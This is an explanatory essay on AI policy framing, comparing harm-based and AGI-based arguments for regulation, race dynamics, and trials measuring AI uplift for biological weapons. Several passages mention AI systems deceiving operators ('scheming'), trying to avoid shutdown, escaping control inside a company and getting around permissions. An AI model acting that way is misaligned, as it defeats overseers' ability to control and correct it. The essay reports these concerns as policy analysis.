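# Governing AI through concrete near-term risks instead of AGI stakes

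## What it means to regulate AI by its concrete harms

Regulating AI by its concrete harms, or the harm framing, is an approach in which lawmakers and advocates justify each rule by a specific kind of damage that people already recognise, such as a biological weapon, a cyberattack, a fraud, or an injury to a child. The alternative, the AGI-stakes framing, justifies rules on the grounds that AI may soon transform the world, determine who holds power, or escape human control. Some people prefer the harm framing because they think these larger claims are wrong or premature. Others believe the claims but leave them out of their arguments, because a government that hears AI will determine who rules the world may conclude that it should build it first.

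Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, but nobody has settled the details. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, covers 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. In 2018, OpenAI described AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Whether a system meets that standard depends partly on what society lets it do. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, from May 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote that an AI cannot do a medical researcher's job, however able it is, if society refuses to let it run large experiments on patients.

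A term like that is hard to use in a statute, so AI bills tend to regulate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and to identify them by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. A common threshold, which California and New York use, is 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion.

Misuse is when a person uses an AI system to do harm. Loss of control is when an AI system acts against its developer's or user's intentions and they cannot stop it. The International AI Safety Report, summarised in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, classes cyberattacks and biological weapons as malicious use, and loss of control as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability. Its third category is systemic risks, such as effects on the labour market. Regulation based on concrete harms tends to focus on misuse, which has an identifiable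 culprit and victim and is often covered by existing law.

A race, finally, is what happens when companies or countries speed up AI development, and cut care, because they fear a rival will get there first. President Trump gave the idea its bluntest form at the United Nations in September 2026. He proposed renaming frontier AI and told world leaders that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins", in the words that Sinha (2026) quoted in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*

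### One testing rule, two justifications

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would have the government test some AI models before developers release them. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, give the department a system's code, training data and weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who released a system without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day. Systems would not have to pass the tests, but officials would report the risks they found and recommend ways to contain them. Within 360 days, the department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight.

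A defender of this rule who uses the harm framing might reason as follows. A model can help a stranger build a weapon or disable a power grid. The people who would be hurt have no say in its release, and the company that profits would not bear most of the loss. Governments already require medicines to be tested before patients take them, and the same caution makes sense for AI models. This argument works whether AGI is two years away or impossible.

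The AGI-stakes argument for the same rule starts from the fact that developers are trying to build AGI. If they succeed and nobody has a reliable way to control such a system, a government that waits to examine the finished product will be too late. Regular testing would show officials how fast systems are improving, and whether they have begun to deceive the people who run them, while there is still time to step in.

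Hawley and Blumenthal's bill addresses both concrete harms and existential risk. Its list of "adverse AI incidents" includes weaponisation by a foreign adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, the erosion of civil liberties, and "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives its operators. The programme must also help Congress judge whether AI could "pose existential threats to humanity", and draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. Supporters emphasised the parts that matched their own concerns. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, described a programme for tracking risks to national security, civil liberties and labour protections. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a supporter writing for the Machine Intelligence Research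 Institute (MIRI) welcomed the same bill as "an exciting step toward preventing catastrophic and existential risks". MIRI has warned for years that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

So the two camps can support the same bill, but they would want it carried out differently. A tester who worries about misuse measures what a malicious person could get out of a model, while a tester who worries about loss of control looks for deception and attempts to avoid shutdown. The two risks also call for tests at different times. A test just before release is early enough to keep a model from outsiders, unless someone steals it first, but a system could escape its developer's control inside the company weeks before release. The bill's ban applies only when a developer gives access to people outside its own custody, although the duty to take part already covers a company that takes steps to begin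 a training run.

Legal wording can also cover more or less than the danger that prompted it. The bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario covers any system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators", which would include a shop's chatbot that grants a refund against company policy. In arms control, wording has been too narrow. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* recounts that the Outer Space Treaty banned weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", but the Soviet Union developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them in orbit.

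Stronger versions of the testing rule have since reached Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 2026) counts three serious proposals: the SAFE AI Act (still a discussion draft), the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. MONITOR would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

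### Three versions of the strategy

People who recommend arguing from concrete harms hold at least three different positions, and critics often aim at one and hit another.

In the harms-first version, near-term harms are the main problem with AI, and talk of AGI distracts from them. Advocates who hold this view give their real reasons in public.

On the tactical version, AGI is the main problem, but arguing from harms is safer or more effective. According to a commenter on the forum essay *AGI Hype*, when people argue that developers should stop because AGI is imminent and could cause extinction, policymakers dismiss the call to stop. The essay attributes this to governments seeing AGI as a strategic asset in an arms race, which makes safety a lower priority. If officials do react that way, advocates have a reason to leave AGI out of their arguments, but the reason they give is then no longer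 the one that matters most to them.

On the shared-rules version, some rules address both concrete harms and AGI risk, so legislators can pass them without settling which concern is the right one. The rationale in another comment under *AGI Hype* is that most current harms come from mechanisms similar in kind, though not in intensity, to those that would make AGI dangerous. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, offers better support. *AI 2027* describes a scenario of very rapid progress, and three of its writers had median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for an AI that does virtually everything as well as top humans. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI's effects to arrive gradually, as those of electricity did. The two groups agreed that frontier developers should have to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should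 evaluate systems during and after training, that whistleblowers need stronger protection, and that governments should build the expertise to evaluate models themselves.

Sharing a rule also doesn't require silence about AGI. In September 2026, the *Statement on RSI 2026* from CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect opened by warning that AI could escape human control and, in the next sentence, that it could be used to manipulate children. It asked governments to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI), the use of AI to build better AI.

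These versions are open to different objections. Evidence that AGI is close weakens the harms-first version but not the tactical version, whose supporters already accept this. The charge of misleading legislators has force only against the tactical version. A critic of the shared-rules version has to argue that the two camps agree on too few rules, and that those rules fall well short of what AGI would require.

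### The case for putting present harms first

AlgorithmWatch, a European advocacy organisation that investigates automated decision-making, has argued at length for regulating AI by its concrete harms. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that they take long-term risks seriously but reject treating AGI, which they call hypothetical, as inevitable. They argue that once people assume AGI is coming, the public stops asking what kinds of AI it wants, who should build them and under what limits, and asks only how to align the superintelligence it expects.

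Loi and colleagues also criticise a way of reasoning common among longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future should dominate decisions now. It multiplies the size of a loss by its probability. If extinction would cost a trillion future lives, a one per cent chance of it counts as a loss of ten billion lives, more than everyone now alive, and so outweighs any present injustice. They reply that these probabilities are personal judgments researchers collect by polling experts, unlike the observed frequency of heads in coin tosses, and that rights and dignity cannot be summed in this way. The calculations may also leave out slower routes to disaster. Human rights violations can erode democracy, and weakened democracies can fail to coordinate, which would leave them unable to deal with an existential threat.

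Their last complaint is that a company can fund research on distant catastrophes and look responsible while avoiding accountability for what its products do now. *AGI Hype* sets out the incentive in a table of outcomes. If governments aim their policies at AGI and AGI never comes, the industry keeps a profitable, controllable technology with few rules on it. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* likewise describes the promise of AGI as "tilting the scales" in debates about AI's effects on society. The complaint fits research grants and voluntary pledges well, but not the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. The bill's text expresses fear of superintelligence, yet it would make companies hand over their model weights or pay $1 million a day.

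There is also a democratic argument for keeping the word AGI in the debate. Leading companies say they are trying to build AGI. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* points out that even a sceptic can use the term to hold these companies to account for that goal and to ask whether the public wants it. But the review accepts AlgorithmWatch's worry that the term can make one kind of future look inevitable.

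Loi and colleagues want to govern the balance of power between companies, governments and the communities that AI affects. They propose assessing how AI systems affect fundamental rights, and they point to their organisation's work on election misinformation from chatbots, the spread of data centres, the conditions of the workers who train AI, and algorithmic discrimination. A law against AI-assisted bioweapons would address almost none of these issues. Harms-first and tactical advocates can therefore both speak of concrete harms but want quite different laws.

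Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, rate the technology much more highly. They call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to want it measured regularly. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that frontier AI agents produced. The researchers plan to repeat the tests with newer models. But they expect the pace of social change to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI capability. They think many AI chief executives ignore these bottlenecks, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slower capability growth as the main source of safety.

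Narayanan and Kapoor base their view of AGI on the distinction they drew in AI Snake Oil between capability and power. Capability is what a system can do when someone sets it a task, while power is what its surroundings allow it to change. A model may write superb code, but whether it can move money or order laboratory supplies depends on the permissions people grant it. They therefore argue that no level of capability marks the point where humans must lose control, and that a company's announcement of AGI would give policymakers nothing to act on.

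Kapoor and colleagues therefore favour policies that address what happens around the model. They want reformed institutions and a broad set of defences, of which alignment, or making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, is only one part. Because they expect highly capable models to stay widely available, they focus on resilience, which is society's ability to absorb harm. They disagree with people who want to shield existing arrangements from AI. For instance, they ask how regulators could speed up the clinical trials that delay new drugs, and they criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

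The weak point is the claim that people can keep withholding power from an AI system, however capable it is. A system that could get around its permissions would have power nobody granted it. In Asterisk, the *AI 2027* team said they expect controls other than alignment to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor expected such controls to keep helping, but they conceded that if strong AGI were built and deployed within the decade, their framework would have failed or stopped being useful.

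The harm framing therefore leaves two questions open. The first is whether it avoids advertising AI as a source of strategic advantage, since a model that legislators consider dangerous because it can cripple a power grid might look like an asset to a general. The second is whether the agencies, tests and legal definitions it creates could later handle superhuman systems, which would be more capable than the best human experts, including the people who test and regulate them.

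## How talk of AGI's importance can feed a race

The tactical case for focusing on concrete harms rests on the claim that officials who learn how powerful AGI could be will want to build it before anyone else does. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, examined this possibility in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, a Cold Takes guide for people who want to warn others about AI.

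He imagines someone trying to make a friend care about AI risk by explaining that AI could become extremely powerful within their lifetimes and that building it too fast could be dangerous. The speaker starts with AI's power, because the friend has no reason to fear a weak technology and because this point is easier to understand. To explain the danger, the speaker has to describe how a system might acquire goals its developers never intended, and why it might behave well in tests and badly later. The friend accepts the first point before understanding the second, and sets out to help the people or countries they like build powerful AI as fast as possible.

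In Karnofsky's terms, the friend has chosen the "competition" frame over the "caution" frame. In the caution frame, a rush to build advanced AI could leave everyone worse off, either because AI systems form dangerous goals or because people scramble to seize power and lock in their own values. People who hold this view want more trust between major powers, less investment in AI, and safety standards. In the competition frame, who leads matters most, because the leading government or company could make many of the decisions about what follows. That favors speeding up AI in less authoritarian countries, or at companies whose leaders seem wise. In Cold Takes' *How to make the best of the most important century?*, Karnofsky gives serious weight to both frames and points out that they can overlap, since a cautious person might want one country to hurry now so that it can slow down later.

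Still, he expects competition to win more support than it deserves. Helping the good side beat the bad side is more rousing than helping everyone avoid a bad outcome, and people are overconfident about which side is good. Speeding up a company's work can be exciting and lucrative in ways that restraint usually isn't. People also find it easier to fear a hostile country than AI with unintended goals, an abstract worry that sounds like science fiction.

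Karnofsky worries most about national security officials. His impression is that government culture is obsessed with staying ahead of other countries and less interested in dangers that threaten every country at once, such as pandemics. There are historical examples for and against this view. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology in the Baruch Plan, which failed amid rivalry with the Soviet Union. But in 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting their missile defences, and many states agreed to ban biological weapons.

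Karnofsky still wants advocates to talk about AI, but to explain in as much detail as they can that an AI system could harm the people who build it, because that gives listeners a reason to slow down. In his own essays on AI's importance, he raised the problem of misaligned AI before discussing how soon powerful systems might arrive. He also accepted podcast invitations but did not seek them out, because he expected people who were already interested to listen more carefully. He does not recommend the harm framing either, and he cautions against relying on risks that are easy to understand. A vague warning can also set off a race, because "dangerous" suggests "powerful".

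### A small model of a briefing

Suppose a briefing can leave an official with two ideas. One is that advanced AI is dangerous to its own builder, which encourages caution. The other is that it would bring decisive power, which encourages racing. The briefing's net effect is the chance of conveying the danger minus the chance of conveying the power. These numbers are invented:

| Briefing | Chance of conveying "dangerous to its own builder" | Chance of conveying "decisive power" | Net effect |
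|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, danger poorly explained | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| Concrete harm | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| AGI, danger well explained | 0.8 | 0.7 | +0.1 |

The harm briefing scores better than the poor AGI briefing because both terms are smaller. Its audience learns less about power, and also less about why a builder should be afraid. The score is still below zero, so an advocate who cared only about preventing a race would do better to say nothing. The reason to give the briefing has to be the laws it helps to pass.

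If the chance of conveying AI's power stays at 0.7, the AGI briefing does better than the harm briefing once its chance of conveying the danger exceeds 0.6. The better choice therefore depends on the speaker's skill and the listener's patience. Karnofsky advises advocates to favour repeated conversations with people who know them over viral posts, which leave little room to explain the danger, the harder idea to convey.

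The model also weights the two effects equally. If an official who joins the race does twice as much damage as a cautious official does good, the well-explained AGI briefing falls to −0.6 and the harm briefing to −0.3. An advocate who fears racing that much has a stronger reason to avoid talking about AGI.

### The valley between ignorance and understanding

Governments become more aware of AGI as they hear more briefings. One advocate of slowing AI has drawn a curve of how this awareness might affect safety, and calls the dip in it the "AGI awakeness valley of doom".

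When officials are barely aware of AGI's importance, the risk is moderate, because they have little reason to race for it but also little reason to take drastic precautions. As their awareness grows, they realise that AGI could give one country a decisive advantage, and they may see China, rather than AI, as the main threat. Safety is lowest at this stage. If their awareness grows a little further, they understand that AI could also threaten the country that builds it, and outcomes are best because they become willing to take ambitious steps, such as a treaty.

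The curve is a sketch that isn't based on measurements. "Awakeness" combines how seriously officials take superintelligence, how much power they think it would bring, and whether they fear a rival or the AI itself. These don't have to change together, so a government might reach the far side of the curve without passing through the valley.

The same advocate describes three routes to slower AI development. In the general-worries route, public anger about jobs, children's safety, deepfakes and fraud pushes politicians to regulate, much as public unease slowed nuclear power and, in Europe, genetically modified crops. This route is the closest to the harm framing and doesn't require anyone in government to believe in AGI, but it works only while national security concerns are weak. Governments that think their country's survival is at stake often override strong domestic objections, as they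 did with civil liberties during the war on terror. A parent's complaint about a chatbot would carry little weight against a claim that China is about to win a decisive advantage. Security arguments do not always prevail, though, and in parts of the United States economic worries defeated attempts to treat COVID-19 as a security emergency.

General worries about AI might also fail to slow the development of stronger systems. Workers and parents object mainly to the products they encounter, so their campaigns could restrict what companies release but still let them build these systems for internal use.

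The existential-risk route requires officials to fear AI itself. They can do so without being very aware of AGI's strategic value, and such fears helped persuade Britain to set up what is now its AI Security Institute. A serious accident could have the same effect, but only if people blame the AI. If they blame terrorists or China, they may conclude that their own side needs better AI. This is a problem for the harm framing because misuse always involves a person to blame.

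In the national-security route, officials decide that superintelligence would endanger their country even if their own government built it. They then seek a verifiable treaty or threaten to sabotage any project that gets close to building it. This route requires a high level of awareness and is fragile. An official who thinks China could hide its data centres, or that American ones are safe from sabotage, can accept everything the advocates say about AI's power and still choose to race.

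Advocates who focus on concrete near-term harms are betting that officials' awareness of AGI's importance will stay low long enough for governments to pass useful laws. That makes sense if they doubt officials would ever become aware enough to move past the urge to race, and if the laws available at low awareness would make the world safe enough. It makes less sense if awareness will rise whatever advocates do.

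### Advice to keep quiet

In December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT came out, Siméon Campos advised people who expected AGI before 2030 to avoid publicising its risks to the general public. He argued in *AGI Timelines in Governance*, posted as simeon_c (2022), that it is hard to explain why AI is dangerous without explaining why it is powerful, so a public campaign might draw governments into the race sooner.

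The advice depends on when AGI arrives. If it arrived before 2030, Campos saw little to gain from alerting governments, because he gave a 70 per cent chance that national policy would have no strong positive effects by then. If it arrived later, he thought governments would probably discover AGI's power anyway, and gave an 80 per cent chance that some would join the race. Staying silent would then achieve little, so advocates could publicise AGI while emphasising its risks.

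Campos estimated a 60 per cent chance that the advice matters more if AGI comes before 2030 than if it comes later. He did not estimate the chance that publicity would do harm. One commenter objected that such a figure doesn't show how much more the advice matters.

Karl von Wendt, a science fiction novelist, disagreed with the advice because he doubted that publicity would change anything. Anyone able to play a part in developing AGI, he thought, was probably already trying. Campos replied that most policymakers had no idea what was going on in AI, and that governments had enormous room to speed it up. He estimated that companies were spending no more than about $200 million on the largest training runs, while a country like France could put $50 billion into AGI. That was a good reason to be careful in 2022, but Campos wrote that the advice would lapse once governments were already discussing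 AGI. Talking about accidental risks would then likely be a good strategy.

### Did warnings cause the race?

OpenAI's founding is the best-documented case. In May 2015 Sam Altman told Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". Nine months later, Musk warned that without the best researchers OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind", Google's AI lab. Both messages appear in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

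Musk gave a similar account in court in 2026. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he traced OpenAI's founding to a discussion with Google co-founder Larry Page, who called him a speciesist for putting humanity's survival above AI's. *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that he testified to having "extreme concerns" about AI and wanting a counterpoint to Google. The judge observed that, despite these risks, Musk was creating a company in the same field.

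Public warnings also contributed to the race. *The end is nigh*, by Alton, reports that Altman called Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to take superintelligent AI seriously, "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky also helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* lists Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* among the motives for founding OpenAI. Karnofsky wrote on Cold Takes that he had seen his story play out in "multiple significant instances", but gave no examples.

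OpenAI's founding does not quite fit that story. Karnofsky's imaginary friend races because the friend has not fully grasped the danger. Musk and Altman took the danger seriously and started a lab anyway, because they thought someone else would build the technology if they did not. So a listener can understand that AI threatens its builder and still decide to build it.

The briefing model therefore needs another term, the chance that a listener who understands the danger also believes rivals would hold back. Suppose that chance is one half, another invented number. The well-explained AGI briefing now has only a 0.4 chance of producing caution, and its net effect drops from +0.1 to −0.3. It would break even only if almost nine in ten of the listeners who understood the danger also believed rivals would hold back. Vice President JD Vance, for example, did not rule out a pause in his response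 to *AI 2027*, but he worried that China would not take one. Advocates who talk about AGI therefore need a credible plan for restraining rivals as well as a clear account of the danger.

Companies also had reasons to speed up that were unrelated to warnings. Emails that OpenAI (2024) published during its legal fight with Musk show commercial and technical pressure, although the company had an interest in which ones it chose. In July 2017, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, estimated that Google Brain, a Google research group, had around 100,000 graphics processors; OpenAI had 600. The company had concluded that it would need billions of dollars for computing, and when its system beat top players at the video game Dota 2 that August, Musk called the win "the triggering event" for its next step. OpenAI later wrote that after it launched ChatGPT and GPT-4, "AGI was no longer a crazy thing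 to consider."

Warnings probably changed who entered the race and when, but profit and visible progress would probably have produced some race without them. Karnofsky himself rejects the view that raising awareness did more harm than good. He thinks that without those efforts, the world might have had more time before dangerous AI arrived, but almost nobody would have been preparing for it.

The evidence is weaker for governments. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. MeriTalk reported that this was its top recommendation. Karnofsky feared this reaction, but the recommendation does not show that safety warnings caused it, since the commission's job was already to study rivalry with China. One commissioner said that China was racing towards AGI, but the report offered no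 evidence for this. In the 2026 podcast episode *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution found it hard to call the contest a race, because the United States prioritises AGI while China focuses on practical uses. If he is right, American officials could start a race because they believe one is already under way.

There is also evidence that blunt warnings can encourage caution. ControlAI (2026), which campaigns against superintelligence, reported that it had briefed 279 lawmakers "without mincing words" about the risks. More than 110 UK lawmakers joined its coalition recognising superintelligence as a national security threat. This counts against the idea that politicians who hear about AGI simply want to build it. But lawmakers who agree to a meeting may be more sympathetic than most, and few of them run defence programmes, so their response is weak evidence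 of how the officials who worry Karnofsky would react.

### How much is left to hide

Superintelligence is now a very public subject. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Altman was already thinking about what comes after it. That month, the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). By September, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed banning it and was gathering senators for a briefing on AI's dangers, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). President Trump gave his United Nations speech on superintelligence the same month. Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. Campos's condition for dropping the advice has been met in Washington.

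The briefing model gives a different result for officials who already believe AI will bring decisive power, since a briefing can't teach them that again. If the chance of newly conveying that idea falls from 0.7 to 0.1, even the poorly explained AGI briefing scores +0.2. The harm briefing can't score above +0.1, because it has only a 0.1 chance of conveying the danger. Allowing for listeners who expect rivals to press on would shrink both scores but would not put the harm briefing ahead. With this audience, an advocate who avoids AGI gains little protection against a race and misses a chance to explain why racing might be a mistake.

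Staying silent also leaves the debate to other people. Transformer argues that because the AI safety community worked behind the scenes, industry lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalised individuals took its place. Leading the Future, a pro-AI political fundraising network, has reported raising more than $75 million.

Some strategic information may still be worth withholding. A state legislator or a small country's defence ministry may have heard of superintelligence and dismissed it as marketing. Officials who take it seriously may not know which abilities would matter most in a war, or how close companies are to building them. An advocate who told them could make a race worse.

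The harm framing may also win votes for reasons unrelated to secrecy. In a Seismic poll cited by Transformer, every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its AI concerns. But even if the harm framing is more popular, that doesn't show that it prevents a race.

### Which harms give the most away

If talk of AI's power feeds a race, briefings about some harms should be riskier than others. An official who hears that AI can break into a power grid also learns that it could break into an enemy's, but would learn almost nothing of military value from hearing that AI can imitate a grandchild's voice to steal money or encourage a teenager to self-harm.

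Suppose both briefings have a 0.1 chance of conveying that AI is dangerous to its builder, while the fraud briefing has a 0.05 chance of conveying decisive power and the cyberattack briefing has a 0.4 chance. Subtracting the second chance from the first gives net effects of +0.05 for fraud and −0.3 for cyberattacks. On these invented numbers, the cyberattack briefing is almost as likely to feed a race as the poorly explained AGI briefing. A briefing on biological weapons would probably fall in between, since most states have renounced them and a contagious disease can spread back to the country that releases it.

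Warnings about harms with military uses should therefore reveal more strategic information than warnings about fraud or child safety. Governments warned about cyberattacks can be expected to seek early access to the most capable models for their own agencies and to try to keep those models from rivals. Their response to warnings about fraud or harm to children would mostly be consumer protection rules. Executive Order 14409, a U.S. presidential order, is an early test of the prediction about cyberattacks.

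If the prediction holds, tactical advocates face a trade-off in choosing which risks to emphasize. Focusing on fraud and child safety would do the least to encourage a race, but rules based on them may do little about systems that could escape human control. Focusing on the risk of cyberattacks would justify closer scrutiny of the most capable models, but it would also give governments a reason to want those models for themselves.

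## Biological weapons and the measurement of uplift

Advocates can partly avoid this trade-off by focusing on biological weapons. An engineered pandemic could kill millions of people, which is enough to justify scrutinising the most capable models, and warnings about one should reveal less that is useful to militaries than warnings about cyberattacks. Some states may still be interested in such weapons, since the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme after it signed the 1972 ban.

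As with other concrete harms, a legislator can support regulation without believing in AGI. They need only believe that a chatbot could coach a terrorist through work that used to take years of training. In the United States, making a biological weapon is already a federal crime, and the health and agriculture departments already oversee laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens. State laws on frontier models now name these weapons in their definitions of catastrophic risk. In October 2026, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, warned that AI could change the biological weapons threat, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

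All of this assumes that AI helps an attacker do more than they could with the textbooks they already have.

### How a trial measures uplift

Researchers call the extra help uplift and define it as a difference between two probabilities:

uplift = P(success with AI) − P(success with ordinary tools)

Ordinary tools are usually a search engine, online videos and published papers. If 5% of people complete a task with those and 10% complete it when they also have AI, the uplift is 5 percentage points. Some researchers report the ratio instead, which here is 2. Ratios can be misleading because a fourfold increase could be a rise from 1% to 4% or from 20% to 80%.

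To estimate the two probabilities, researchers recruit people who resemble the attacker they are worried about, such as novices with no laboratory training. They randomly assign each person to a group with AI or a comparison group without it, so talent and motivation should be similar in both. They can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they choose a harmless task that needs similar skills. Judges then score the results without knowing which group produced them.

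Chance can still hide an effect. Suppose each group has 75 people, and 5% succeed without AI and 10% with it. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary if the researchers repeated the trial, is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 75 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 75) ≈ 0.043

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the 5-point difference, from about −3 to +13 points. It includes zero, so the researchers would report no significant effect even if AI had really doubled the success rate. For an 80% chance of detecting that doubling, they would need more than 400 people in each group.

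### From written plans to the laboratory

The first well-known trials, which RAND and OpenAI published in early 2024, compared written plans and used models that are now long out of date. RAND, an American research institute, had small teams play attackers and found no significant difference between the plans of teams with and without a chatbot. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

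By early 2025, models were outscoring specialists on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on test questions in the experts' own specialities, according to a post from the AI evaluator METR (2026). In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the newer Beam model scored 52% on the same test, compared with 21.1% for human experts, and tied for third place among 13 models. All 13 models scored above the experts' 31% on a companion test about human pathogens.

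These scores measure what a model knows, but uplift depends on what a person can do with the model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, some with AI and some with only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, they also beat experts who had no AI. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, which suggests that the novices didn't know how to use them well.

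*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of practical work. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, brought 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and gave the other 76 the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

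Participants worked without a teacher on five tasks that modelled the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether they completed the three core tasks. Couriers collected samples under coded names and mixed the two groups' work before anyone scored it.

Four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The measured uplift was slightly negative, but the ratio of the two rates had a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the true effect could plausibly have been anything from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by about two and a half.

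The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Its results are good evidence against a 20-point increase in the success rate, but weak evidence against a smaller one.

Other measures tended to favour the AI group. On 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked, more people succeeded in the AI group than in the comparison group. In the task of keeping cells alive, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the comparison group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with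 an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the AI users' confidence that the models were helping them fell between the second week and the eighth.

A member of the trial team wrote for METR that the result surprised most of the experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. A later study complicates that reading. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reviewed the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts. One task began with picking the right components from a list, which participants could do on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having solved this step because they had requested the right components, but many had also requested wrong ones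 and then used those. Only 29 went on to use the right components with the right method, and 12 of them finished the task.

About 21% of the people who reached the laboratory with a workable plan succeeded there on the original count, and as many as 41% did on the new count. Much of what had looked like poor laboratory skill was the result of bad advice from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The newer models also handle poorly worded questions better. The 41% figure may overstate how well novices in general would do, since people who arrived at a workable plan could also have been better at laboratory work. Still, a trial of 2025 models is weak evidence of what a novice could do with a current one.

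### Why companies switched on safeguards

The companies acted without waiting for the laboratory trial. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than it had used before. Zhang and colleagues report that the company's own trials, which showed notable uplift for novices on acquiring bioweapons, contributed to the decision. They add that earlier uplift studies had small samples of perhaps eight to ten people.

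Two months later OpenAI applied its safeguards for "High" biological capability to ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI conceded that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could provide meaningful help. Active Site's participants were still in the laboratory at the time.

Both companies have kept the safeguards and still describe them as a precaution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) treats the model as able to give novices meaningful help with known threats because it exceeded the company's warning levels on three of four tests. The company thinks two of those tests may have become too easy to be useful. It also counts refusals as correct answers so that they don't hide what the model can do, and this raises scores. OpenAI accepts that further laboratory trials may change its conclusion.

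Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model crosses the first if it could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a known type of weapon capable of catastrophic damage. In its September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, the company found it hard to say with full confidence whether the model had crossed this threshold, and applied the protections anyway. A model crosses the second threshold, which concerns new weapons, if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

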